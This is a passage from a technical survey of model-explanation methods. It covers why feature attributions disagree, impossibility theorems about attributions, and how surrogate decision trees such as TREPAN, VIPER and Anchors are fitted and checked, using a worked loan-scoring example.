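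Krishna and colleagues compared six feature-attribution methods on four datasets and eight models, ranging from logistic regression to image and text networks. The methods often disagreed, for every kind of model and data. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

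*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree about it. This might make the model easier to explain, but agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right. Occlusion and gradient times input agree exactly about the loan applicant who scores 80, and both double-count the bonus for having high income and low debt.

### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

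Much of the disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. The proof mentioned earlier, that eight common methods are all local linear fits, comes from Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju's *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). The fits differ in their neighbourhood, meaning the altered inputs that count, and in their loss, since some match the black box's outputs and others match its gradients. The loan scores for the applicant with high income and low debt show the effect:

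| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model matches | Income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Points extremely close to the applicant | Gradients | 50 | 30 |
| Integrated gradients | The straight line from an all-zero baseline | Gradients | 40 | 20 |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Outputs | 50 | 30 |
| LIME, with a weight of 0.25 per changed feature | Combinations of features, with more weight on close ones | Outputs | 46 | 26 |
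| Kernel SHAP | Combinations of features, with Shapley weights | Outputs | 40 | 20 |

None of these rows contains a mistake, because each pair of scores is correct for its own neighbourhood and loss.

Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear model could achieve over all inputs. For the loan formula, that minimum is 5 points. The gradient's linear model is exact at the applicant's score of 80, but it predicts 0 for someone with neither advantage, who actually scores 20.

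The choice between conflicting methods therefore depends on what the user wants to know. A tiny neighbourhood suits someone interested in the effect of a tiny change, but comparing the applicant with a baseline requires a neighbourhood that reaches the baseline. Han and colleagues add a useful test. If the black box is itself linear, a method should be able to recover it exactly under some setting. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM fall outside their scheme, so it doesn't explain why those two differ from the rest.

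### A limit on predicting small changes

People often read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than guessing for methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
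- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes under study. The possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to satisfy this.

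A user who sees the attribution but not the model must decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with this feature". The user's probability of answering correctly has a lowest value across all rising models and another across all falling models. By the theorem, these two lowest values add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

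An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is 0 in the baseline and 1 for the applicant. In model A, the output always equals the feature. In model B, the output rises from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls by 2 points per unit, reaching 1 at the applicant's value. Every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. Yet a small increase from the applicant's value raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The proof generalizes this example by showing that changes to the model far from the input can produce any score without changing the model's behavior near the input.

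The theorem shows that SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee an answer to this particular question. Their scores still correctly divide the difference from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem more broadly, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and integrated gradients do satisfy completeness and linearity.

It is also a worst-case result, so the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well each method could predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular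 data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

The gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. In the example, it is 1 for model A and −2 for model B. All the usual methods work if the model is linear. A user can also change the feature and query the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, finding over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. A customer who asks about one specific rise in income needs only one query.

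*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that common explanations give no information about a model that could be arbitrarily complex, but become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. Attribution scores should therefore come with evidence for that assumption, such as a good linear fit on new altered inputs.

### Two copies of the same signal

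A different problem appears when a bank retrains its model. Because income and homeownership are interchangeable in the loan data, the random seed alone could determine which one the new formula uses.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it reflects what the particular model uses.
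- **Stable:** it stays the same when the model is retrained.
- **Complete:** it ranks every feature above or below every other, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.)

The loan formulas illustrate the proof. A faithful ranking puts income above homeownership for one formula and below it for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both formulas, and a complete ranking can't leave the two features tied. Conditional Shapley values depend only on the population and the predicted scores here, so they give income and homeownership 10.8 points each for either formula. This result is stable, but the tie makes the ranking incomplete and doesn't show which feature the formula uses.

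In practice the copies are rarely perfect. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, a credit model uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, whose correlation is often between 0.7 and 0.85 in absolute value. Over 20 retrainings, either could rank as the main factor about half the time, so the reason on a customer's refusal notice could depend on the random seed.

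How credit is split between correlated features also depends on the kind of model. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, and the feature chosen first tends to keep most of the credit. In an idealized version where two features have correlation ρ, the one chosen first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, or about five times as much when ρ = 0.9. Random forests build their trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the forest grows.

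Even so, the attribution for one fixed model isn't arbitrary. If the bank used the income formula to refuse someone, the explanation should name income, even if next year's model uses homeownership. The theorem matters much more to someone who wants to know which feature is important in lending generally, because one model isn't enough to determine that.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend an averaging method called DASH for that broader question. It trains about 25 models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages those values across the models. Suppose 13 of 25 loan models use income and 12 use homeownership. If the average absolute SHAP value in each model is 20 points for the feature it uses and 0 for the other, the DASH averages are 10.4 for income and 9.6 for homeownership.

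To find out whether a gap like this means anything, they divide the average difference by its standard error:

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

where *M* is the number of models. Here the average difference is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 20, so Z is about 0.2. Caraker and colleagues treat a pair as unstable if Z is below 1.96, and the honest result is a tie. For features that do differ, they report that 25 or more models reduce the rate of reversed rankings below 1%.

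Averaging gives up completeness for stability, and it requires many training runs. It also describes a group of models that the bank may never use. A customer refused by the income formula would be told that homeownership mattered almost as much as income, which is false for that decision. The average is better suited to research and to choosing which features to collect. A report on a deployed model can include it as a warning about retraining.

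### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's survey ends with a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. The checklist is based on five choices that determine what a score means, though most methods involve only some of them.

| Choice | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model outputs when a feature is unknown | Unknown features drawn from the whole population |
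| Reference | What the method compares the input with | An average applicant, or an all-zero baseline |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | A straight line in 100 steps |
| Perturbation distribution | How the method alters the input | LIME's on-off combinations and kernel width |
| Conservation rule | How the method divides relevance at each layer | LRP with equal shares for multiplied factors |

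A report of a feature attribution should also identify the model version, give the spread of scores over repeated runs and list any strongly correlated features. If it cites a deletion or ROAR result, it should give the value that replaced the removed features and the result for a random ranking. Most importantly, it should state the question that the scores are used to answer.

For the approved loan applicant, a short report could read as follows:

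The applicant scored 80, which is 35 points above the population average of 45. Marginal Shapley values, computed exactly from all eight subsets of the three features, attribute 22.5 points to high income, 12.5 to low debt and 0 to homeownership. Income and homeownership match for every applicant in the population, so a retrained model could use homeownership instead of income. The attributions explain the difference from the average and do not predict the effect of a change in income.

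## Fitting a decision tree to a model's answers

A feature attribution explains one output at a time. An auditor who wants a rule that covers all the outputs can fit a surrogate tree in four steps:

1. Collect inputs, either from existing records or by generating new ones.
2. Run the model on each input and use its output as the label.
3. Grow a decision tree on the labelled inputs.
4. Limit the size of the tree so that a person can read it.

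Step 2 makes the tree a surrogate. The tree learns to predict which applicants the model approves, including the ones it approves by mistake, whereas a tree trained on repayment records would learn to predict which applicants repaid their loans.

### One split by hand

Most algorithms for growing trees, including the widely used CART, are greedy. At each node they try every available test and keep the one that best separates the labels. A common measure of how mixed a group's labels are is the Gini impurity:

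H = 1 − Σ p_y²

Here *p_y* is the share of the group with label *y*. The impurity is 0 if everyone has the same label and 0.5 if the group is split evenly between two labels. A test's gain is the group's impurity minus the average impurity of the two subgroups, weighted by size.

The bank's model approves two of the eight combinations of high income, low debt and homeowner. If all eight are equally likely, the impurity at the root is 1 − (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.375.

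| Test | Approved if yes | Approved if no | Average impurity after the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Low debt | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Homeowner | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.375 | 0 |

Income and debt tie, so the algorithm can start with either. If it starts with income, all the low earners are refused, so they need no further test. The high earners have an impurity of 0.5, and testing their debt reduces it to 0. The finished tree has two tests and three leaves, and it gives the same answer as the model on all eight combinations.

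If the tree were fitted only to applicants who exist in the population, homeownership would have the same gain as income, 0.125, and CART could choose it instead. The labels also affect the tree. If it predicts scores instead of decisions, CART chooses the test that most reduces the variance of the scores, which is 525 at the root. Income reduces it by 400 and debt by 100, so there is no tie, but the tree now needs three tests and four leaves.

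### TREPAN

With a fixed set of records, a tree runs short of data as it grows. If 1,000 records divide evenly at every test, a node five levels down has about 31 of them, which may be too few to choose the next test well. A surrogate can avoid this problem because the model can label as many new inputs as necessary. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built TREPAN on this idea:

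1. Label the training inputs with the network's outputs, and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity here covers only those inputs.
3. Generate new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that leaf, and label them with the network.
4. Choose the best test for these inputs, and replace the leaf with the test and two new leaves.
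5. Close a new leaf if further queries show, with high confidence, that nearly all its inputs get the same output.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no open leaves remain or the tree reaches its size limit.

The product in step 2 is the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that leaf. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs with a fidelity of 95% has a value of 0.02. A leaf that receives 10% with a fidelity of 70% has a value of 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first.

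TREPAN can combine several conditions in an *m*-of-*n* test, which is true if at least *m* of its *n* conditions hold. To build one, it starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one. In the loan example, it could start with high income, add low debt and raise *m* to 2. The resulting test, 2-of-{high income, low debt}, reproduces the bank's decisions in a single node.

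To generate an input, TREPAN draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path. It would therefore create high earners who rent, and these are needed to separate the effect of income from that of homeownership. As with marginal Shapley values, the drawback is that the tree may use some of its tests to describe the model's behaviour on people who don't exist.

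Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows trees directly from the training labels. TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs to choose the test at each node, and its trees were limited to 15 internal nodes.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
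| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every dataset, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. Their node counts understate their complexity, because an *m*-of-*n* test takes longer to read than a single condition. On the promoter data, TREPAN's trees had an average of 23.8 conditions, including each one inside an *m*-of-*n* test, compared with 11.2 for C4.5's.

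On the promoter data, the tree and the network disagreed on one case in seven. The averages imply that the tree was right in about 40% of these disagreements. Those correct answers raise the tree's accuracy, but every disagreement makes it a less faithful explanation of the network.

### New samples at every node

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) also generate new inputs at each node, but they draw all the features together. They first describe the training inputs as several bell-shaped clusters by fitting a mixture of Gaussians. At each node, the algorithm calculates how likely each cluster is to produce an input that satisfies the path's tests, picks a cluster according to those probabilities, and draws each feature from the permitted part of its range.

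An earlier method by Breiman and Shang drew inputs from the whole distribution and discarded those that failed the tests on the path to a node. If one input in 1,000 reaches the node, the method needs about 1,000 draws to get one usable input, so the lower parts of the tree get little new data.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani compared their trees with CART trees trained on the original inputs and the model's labels for them. For the three medical datasets below, they measured fidelity with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed positives and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect agreement. For the other two, they used the mean squared difference from the model's output, so lower is better.

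| Dataset | Imitating a random forest: new method | Imitating a random forest: CART | Imitating a neural network: new method | Imitating a neural network: CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (F1) | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology (F1) | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer (F1) | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy (error) | 2.29 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.59 |
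| Student grades (error) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The new method also did better on two control problems. It matched 81.3% of the actions of a controller for a car on a hill, compared with 78.6% for CART, and reduced the error for a pendulum controller from 1.66 to 0.56. Many of the other improvements are small. On the student grades, the error depended much more on the model than on the method, and was about ten times as large for the neural network as for the forest.

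Bastani, Kim and Bastani prove that, with enough samples, their tree converges to the one the greedy procedure would grow from unlimited data. This doesn't guarantee that the greedy tree resembles the model. Suppose the bank approved applicants who had either high income or low debt but not both. With the eight combinations equally likely, every possible first test would have a gain of 0. An algorithm that stops at zero gain would return one leaf with a fidelity of 50%, even though a tree with three tests would match the model exactly.

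Realistic sampling also has a drawback in the loan example. A mixture that fits the population well would rarely or never produce a high earner who rents, so the tree could test homeownership instead of income. However, samples from the mixture give a better estimate of the tree's fidelity for real applicants than TREPAN's inputs do.

### Weighting the costly mistakes

Some models choose a series of actions, such as moving a paddle in a video game. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and fitting a tree to one raises two further problems. The tree's mistakes can lead to situations that the original network never encountered, so records of the network's actions don't show what to do in them. Some mistakes also matter more than others, because a wrong move may be harmless in one situation and lose the game in another.

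An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, addresses the first problem by letting the tree play and recording what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, add weights for the cost of mistakes. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Let the network play, and record each situation, or state, with the action the network chose.
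2. Draw a sample of the recorded states in proportion to their weights, and grow a CART tree on it.
3. Let the tree play, label the states it reaches with the network's actions, and add them to the records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the tree that does best in validation.

The weight of a state *s* is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where *Q(s, a)* is the total reward to expect after taking action *a* and then following the network, and *V(s)* is the same quantity for the network's own choice. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9.9 in one state, and 10 and 0 in another. If the network picks the better action both times, the weights are 0.1 and 10, so the tree sees the second state 100 times as often. For networks that output only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of *Q*.

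In these tasks, how often a policy agrees with the expert can be a poor guide to how much reward it earns. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama construct a task in which one policy differs from the expert on a tiny share of steps but earns no reward because it goes wrong at a critical point, while another differs on a large share of steps and earns almost the maximum.

VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAGGER's. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned perfect scores on the video game Pong, a simplified version of it, and balancing a pole on a cart. The Pong tree's inputs were the positions of the objects rather than the pixels.

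The aim was a policy simple enough to verify mathematically. A conference poster by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama describes a 31-node tree for the simplified Pong, extracted from a network of 600 neurons. An automated solver took less than five seconds to check whether the tree could lose. It found one losing case, with the ball starting on the right, which disappeared when the researchers made the paddle slightly longer. The proof applies only to the tree, so the guarantee holds only if the tree is used in place of the network.

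VIPER doesn't always find a good tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted policy performs poorly if a tree approximates the expert badly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

### Trustee

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, wanted trees that experts could use to look for faults in models that detect malicious network traffic. They argue that a fixed node limit, as in TREPAN, can leave out important rules. Their method, Trustee, therefore grows large trees first and prunes them afterwards:

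1. Label the training data with the model's outputs.
2. Draw a random sample, and grow a CART tree on one part of it.
3. Find the cases in the other part that the tree gets wrong, and add them to the data again with the model's labels, so that they count for more in later samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune it to the *k* branches that cover the most inputs.
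6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 to get several pruned trees, and return the one that agrees most with the others on average.

Agreement is the share of inputs for which two trees give the same answer. Suppose trees A and B agree on 95% of inputs, A and C on 90%, and B and C on 80%. The average agreement is 92.5% for A, 87.5% for B and 85% for C, so Trustee returns A. Choosing the tree with the highest average makes the explanation less likely to depend on one unusual sample.

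By pruning the tree, the user can control how much there is to read. In the two-test loan tree, the largest branch refuses low earners and covers half the applicants. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the small branches of a large tree often reflect overfitting to the training data. But an auditor may be looking for a rule that affects only 1% of applicants, and pruning would probably remove it. The user can choose a larger *k* and run Trustee again, though the new run may start from a different tree.

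Trustee reuses the training data and never invents inputs, so it can't distinguish income from homeownership in the loan population.

### Compiling an ensemble into one tree

If the model is an ensemble of decision trees, an exact surrogate is possible. Suppose a forest has three trees that vote on each loan. One approves high earners, one approves applicants with low debt, and one rejects everyone. The majority approves only high earners with low debt, so a single tree that tests income and debt gives the same answer as the forest for every input.

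Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, give an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree. The thresholds in the ensemble's tests divide the input space into a grid of cells, and the ensemble's answer is constant within each cell. A region is a rectangular block of cells. The smallest depth *D* of a tree for a region *R* follows from the depths for smaller regions:

D(R) = 0 if every cell in *R* has the same answer

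D(R) = min over splits of R into R₁ and R₂ of [ 1 + max(D(R₁), D(R₂)) ] otherwise

For the loan forest, splitting on income leaves one region that needs no test and one that needs a single test, so the depth is 2. Splitting on homeownership first leaves the whole problem unsolved on both sides, which gives a depth of 3, so the algorithm never starts with homeownership.

The difficulty is the number of regions. If feature *j* has *hⱼ* thresholds, there are

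∏ⱼ (hⱼ + 1)(hⱼ + 2) / 2

of them. Three yes-or-no features give 27 regions, but ten features with nine thresholds each give about 2.5 × 10¹⁷. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Even checking that a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere is NP-hard.

Many practical cases are still solvable because the algorithm stores earlier results and skips most regions. Vidal and Ferry say the same of combinatorial problems in general, and note that leading solvers for one common class have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, on six datasets. Average times to find the shallowest tree ranged from 0.01 to 39 seconds. Minimizing the number of leaves instead took about 23 minutes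 on the breast-cancer data. The time grew exponentially with the number of features but much more slowly with the number of trees.

An exact tree can be too large to read. The forests had about 51 leaves in total, but the shallowest equivalent trees averaged 567, and the breast-cancer tree had 2,279. Many of these leaves cover combinations of features that never occur in the data. Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training case on one side, which reduced the average to 33 leaves and changed the average accuracy only from 80.4% to 80.3%. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case but may disagree with it on other inputs.

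They also give a faster method, whose trees still match the ensemble exactly but may not be the smallest possible. It chooses each split from a random sample of 1,000 cells, and creates a leaf only when a solver has proved that the ensemble gives the same answer throughout the region. The average time fell from 6.7 to 0.28 seconds, and the trees were about 23% deeper than the shallowest possible. Both methods require the ensemble's thresholds and votes, so someone who can only query the model can't use them.

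### Trees and rules for a single case

A global tree with 95% fidelity disagrees with the model on one input in twenty. If an applicant who asks for an explanation is one of those, the tree's path can't explain the decision. Even when the tree and the model agree, a tree with 15 tests for the whole population may have none left for the features that matter for a small group. A local tree uses all its tests on inputs similar to one case, so it is the better choice for explaining an individual decision, or when no readable tree imitates the whole model well. An audit of the whole model still needs a global tree.

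*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced LORE, which produces a rule and counterfactuals from the same local tree. LORE uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidate inputs, to create cases similar to the applicant's, some with the same outcome and some with the opposite one. It then grows a tree on these cases, and the path that the applicant follows gives the rule. For the refused applicant with high income and high debt, the rule could be "if income is high and debt is high, refuse". A neighbouring path gives the counterfactual "if income is high and debt is low, approve".

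*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), which also presents LORE, argues that such rules are easier to follow than LIME's scores. But a path can contain unnecessary conditions. In this example, high debt alone guarantees a refusal, and income appears in the rule only because the tree tested it first.

Anchors, from the developers of LIME, searches for a short rule directly. According to *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early account of the method, an anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that nearly fixes the model's answer. Two numbers describe it:

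- **Precision:** the share of altered inputs meeting the conditions that get the same answer as the original.
- **Coverage:** the share of all inputs that meet the conditions.

*MAnchors* (2025) describes the goal as the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach a required precision with high probability. For the same refused applicant, who also owns a home, and with the eight combinations equally likely, the candidates include the following:

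| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 75% | 100% |
| High income | 50% | 50% |
| Homeowner | 75% | 50% |
| High debt | 100% | 50% |
| High income and high debt | 100% | 25% |

At a required precision of 95%, the anchor is high debt. At 70%, the rule with no conditions would qualify, and the reader would learn only that the bank refuses most people.

Anchors estimates a rule's precision from samples, and it draws more samples for the rules that are hardest to separate. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default software for text looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the largest coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more. High precision can also make a rule narrow. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) tested Anchors on tree ensembles, where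 it always exceeded its default precision threshold of 95%. Its rules had fairly high coverage for single trees and random forests, but for LightGBM, a more complex kind of ensemble, their coverage was lower than that of the paper's own method.

If an anchor's precision is even slightly below 100%, the model can behave in any way on the remaining inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* therefore extends its result about arbitrarily complex models to such anchors. An anchor with perfect precision is informative, and so is a less precise one if the user knows that the model is equivalent to a tree of limited depth.

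### Trees inside LIME

Other methods keep LIME's sampling but fit a tree instead of a weighted sum. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, use a photograph of a husky to show why a sum can fail. With only the most important patch visible, the classifier gave the label "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%. Uncovering the next patch raised this by only 4 percentage points, although LIME had given that patch a score of 0.3. Neighbouring patches share much of the same information, which a sum counts twice.

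LIMEtree fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes, so that the explanations for different classes can't contradict each other. It starts with a single level and adds more until the tree reaches the required fidelity. It then replaces the value in each leaf with the model's actual output for the least altered input that reaches the leaf.

Suppose a tree with one test, on income, explains the applicant who scores 80. If all combinations have equal weight, the high-income leaf contains scores of 50 and 80 and predicts their average, 65. LIMEtree changes this to 80, the correct score for the applicant. It also changes the low-income leaf from 25 to 30, the correct score for someone who differs only in income. However, the tree now overestimates a high earner with high debt by 30 points instead of 15. The guarantee therefore applies to explanations based on those chosen inputs, not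 to every what-if question a user might ask.

*Tilia* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaces LIME's linear model with a regression tree and chooses the tree's depth, from 2 to 10, by cross-validation. This raised the average R² by 0.32 across eight tabular datasets, and from 0.17 to 0.99 for one class of iris flowers. But when the samples came from CALIME, a LIME variant whose samples follow causal links between features, using a tree instead of a linear model lowered R² on the diabetes data from 0.94 to 0.76.

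A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, too many to read easily as a rule, so Tilia instead reports a score for each feature, based on how much the feature's tests reduce impurity. These scores start out non-negative, and Tilia then adds a minus sign for classes other than the predicted one. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the model's output.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared linear and tree surrogates for a neural network on eight datasets. They also tested neural decision trees, which start as ordinary trees. Their method then replaces the sharp thresholds with gradual transitions and adjusts them by gradient descent. The table shows five of the datasets.

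| Dataset | Linear (R²) | Tree (R²) | Neural decision tree (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

Ordinary trees beat the linear model on six of the eight datasets but lost clearly on Diabetes and Ames Housing, likely because the network was close to linear around those inputs. Trees need many leaves to approximate a sum. If a model adds up ten independent features, each spread evenly over its range, a tree that splits every feature once needs 1,024 leaves and reaches an R² of only 0.75. A linear model reproduces the same function with ten coefficients.

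Neural decision trees fit best on seven of the eight datasets. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos consider them as readable as ordinary trees, because a user can still trace a path from root to leaf. But when the transitions are gradual, an input passes partly down both sides of each test, so one path no longer accounts for the whole prediction. It therefore makes sense to fit a linear model and a small ordinary tree to the same samples, and to use a neural decision tree only if neither fits well.

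## Checking a surrogate tree

The usual test of a surrogate tree is its fidelity to the model. For a tree *T*, a model *f* and *N* inputs,

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ 1[T(x) = f(x)]

where the bracket counts 1 for an agreement and 0 for a disagreement. For models that output scores, R² or the mean squared difference does the same job. The test inputs don't need correct labels, but they should be new, because a large tree can memorize the model's answers to the inputs used to grow it.

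### Which inputs to test on

In the loan example, a tree that tests homeownership and then low debt agrees with the model on every real applicant, although the model never uses homeownership.

If an auditor instead samples the three features independently, the tree disagrees with the model whenever debt is low and income doesn't match homeownership. That happens in two of the eight combinations, so agreement falls to 75%.

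| Tree | Agreement on real applicants | Agreement on all eight combinations | Agreement where the model approves, all eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Homeowner, then debt | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Refuse everyone | 75% | 75% | 0% |

The last row shows why a fidelity figure needs a point of comparison. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a score that includes one:

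skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement ÷ reference's disagreement)

With "refuse everyone" as the reference, the homeowner tree has a skill of 1 (perfect) on real applicants and 0 (no better than the reference) on the eight combinations.

High average fidelity can also hide a tree's failure to match the model on a rare group or on the model's mistakes. If 2% of applicants are self-employed and the model refuses them all, a tree that approves them all could still have 98% fidelity. If the model is right about 95% of applicants, a tree with 95% fidelity may match all of the model's correct decisions and none of its mistakes, which are what an auditor most wants to find. It therefore helps to report fidelity separately for each important group and, where the true outcomes are known, for the cases the model got wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes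 using separate figures for each output class when one class is much more common.

Burger measured how much error an average can hide, using local surrogates instead of trees. Burger fitted a simple logistic model around each of 50 points where a small neural network was almost undecided between two classes. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094 close to the point being explained. Only about 4% of the test inputs fell that close, so they hardly affected the average. Each leaf of a global tree likewise contributes to the tree's fidelity in proportion to the number of inputs it receives.

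A surrogate with high fidelity can still miss what makes the model accurate. In several regression tasks in *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a neural network but predicted the real outcomes less accurately than the network did. In some cases it did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Realistic or informative queries

Real applicants are the right test inputs for measuring how well the tree describes the bank's present decisions. When two features always match among real applicants, only invented applicants can show which one the model uses. But low fidelity on combinations of features that never occur may not matter to anyone.

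Some invented inputs are impossible. Burger added random noise to census records, and about 73% of the results broke physical constraints, such as the rule that a capital gain can't be negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Capital gains and losses are mostly zero in these data, so symmetric noise makes at least one of them negative about three times in four. A high earner who rents is a much better query, because such a person could be a real applicant.

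The most efficient query is one for which two candidate trees give different predictions, because the model's output rules out one of them. A query about the renter can distinguish the income tree from the homeowner tree only if the renter also has low debt, since both trees predict refusal for anyone with high debt. A report should give separate fidelity figures for real and invented inputs, and explain how the auditor created the invented ones.

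### Size against fidelity

More leaves usually let a tree follow the model more closely, but they also make it harder to read. Other surrogates have the same trade-off. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote formulas to imitate 32 clinical models. These formulas had an average error of 0.126 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's formulas, but they were longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42.

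In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid by switching equipment between busbars, the conductors that join lines inside a substation. They then fitted a small tree, with at most 100 leaves, to the network's actions. The tree picked the network's first choice out of 219 possible actions in 78.3% of test states, and one of its top three in 99.9%.

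These figures cover only stressed states, because the researchers recorded the network's actions only when some line was above 85% of its limit. They also depend heavily on one leaf, which assigns the same action to 89.6% of the samples. The other 99 leaves cover the rest, so they can change the overall agreement by only about ten percentage points.

The tree controlled the grid better than the network, keeping it running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulated episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and sometimes picked poor actions at random, whereas the tree always picks the same action in the same state. An operator could reasonably consider using this tree in place of the network, but would need safeguards, because in one episode the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The tree is a doubtful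 explanation of the network, however, and an operator shouldn't use it to find out what the network responds to. Permutation importance showed that the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each element was connected to.

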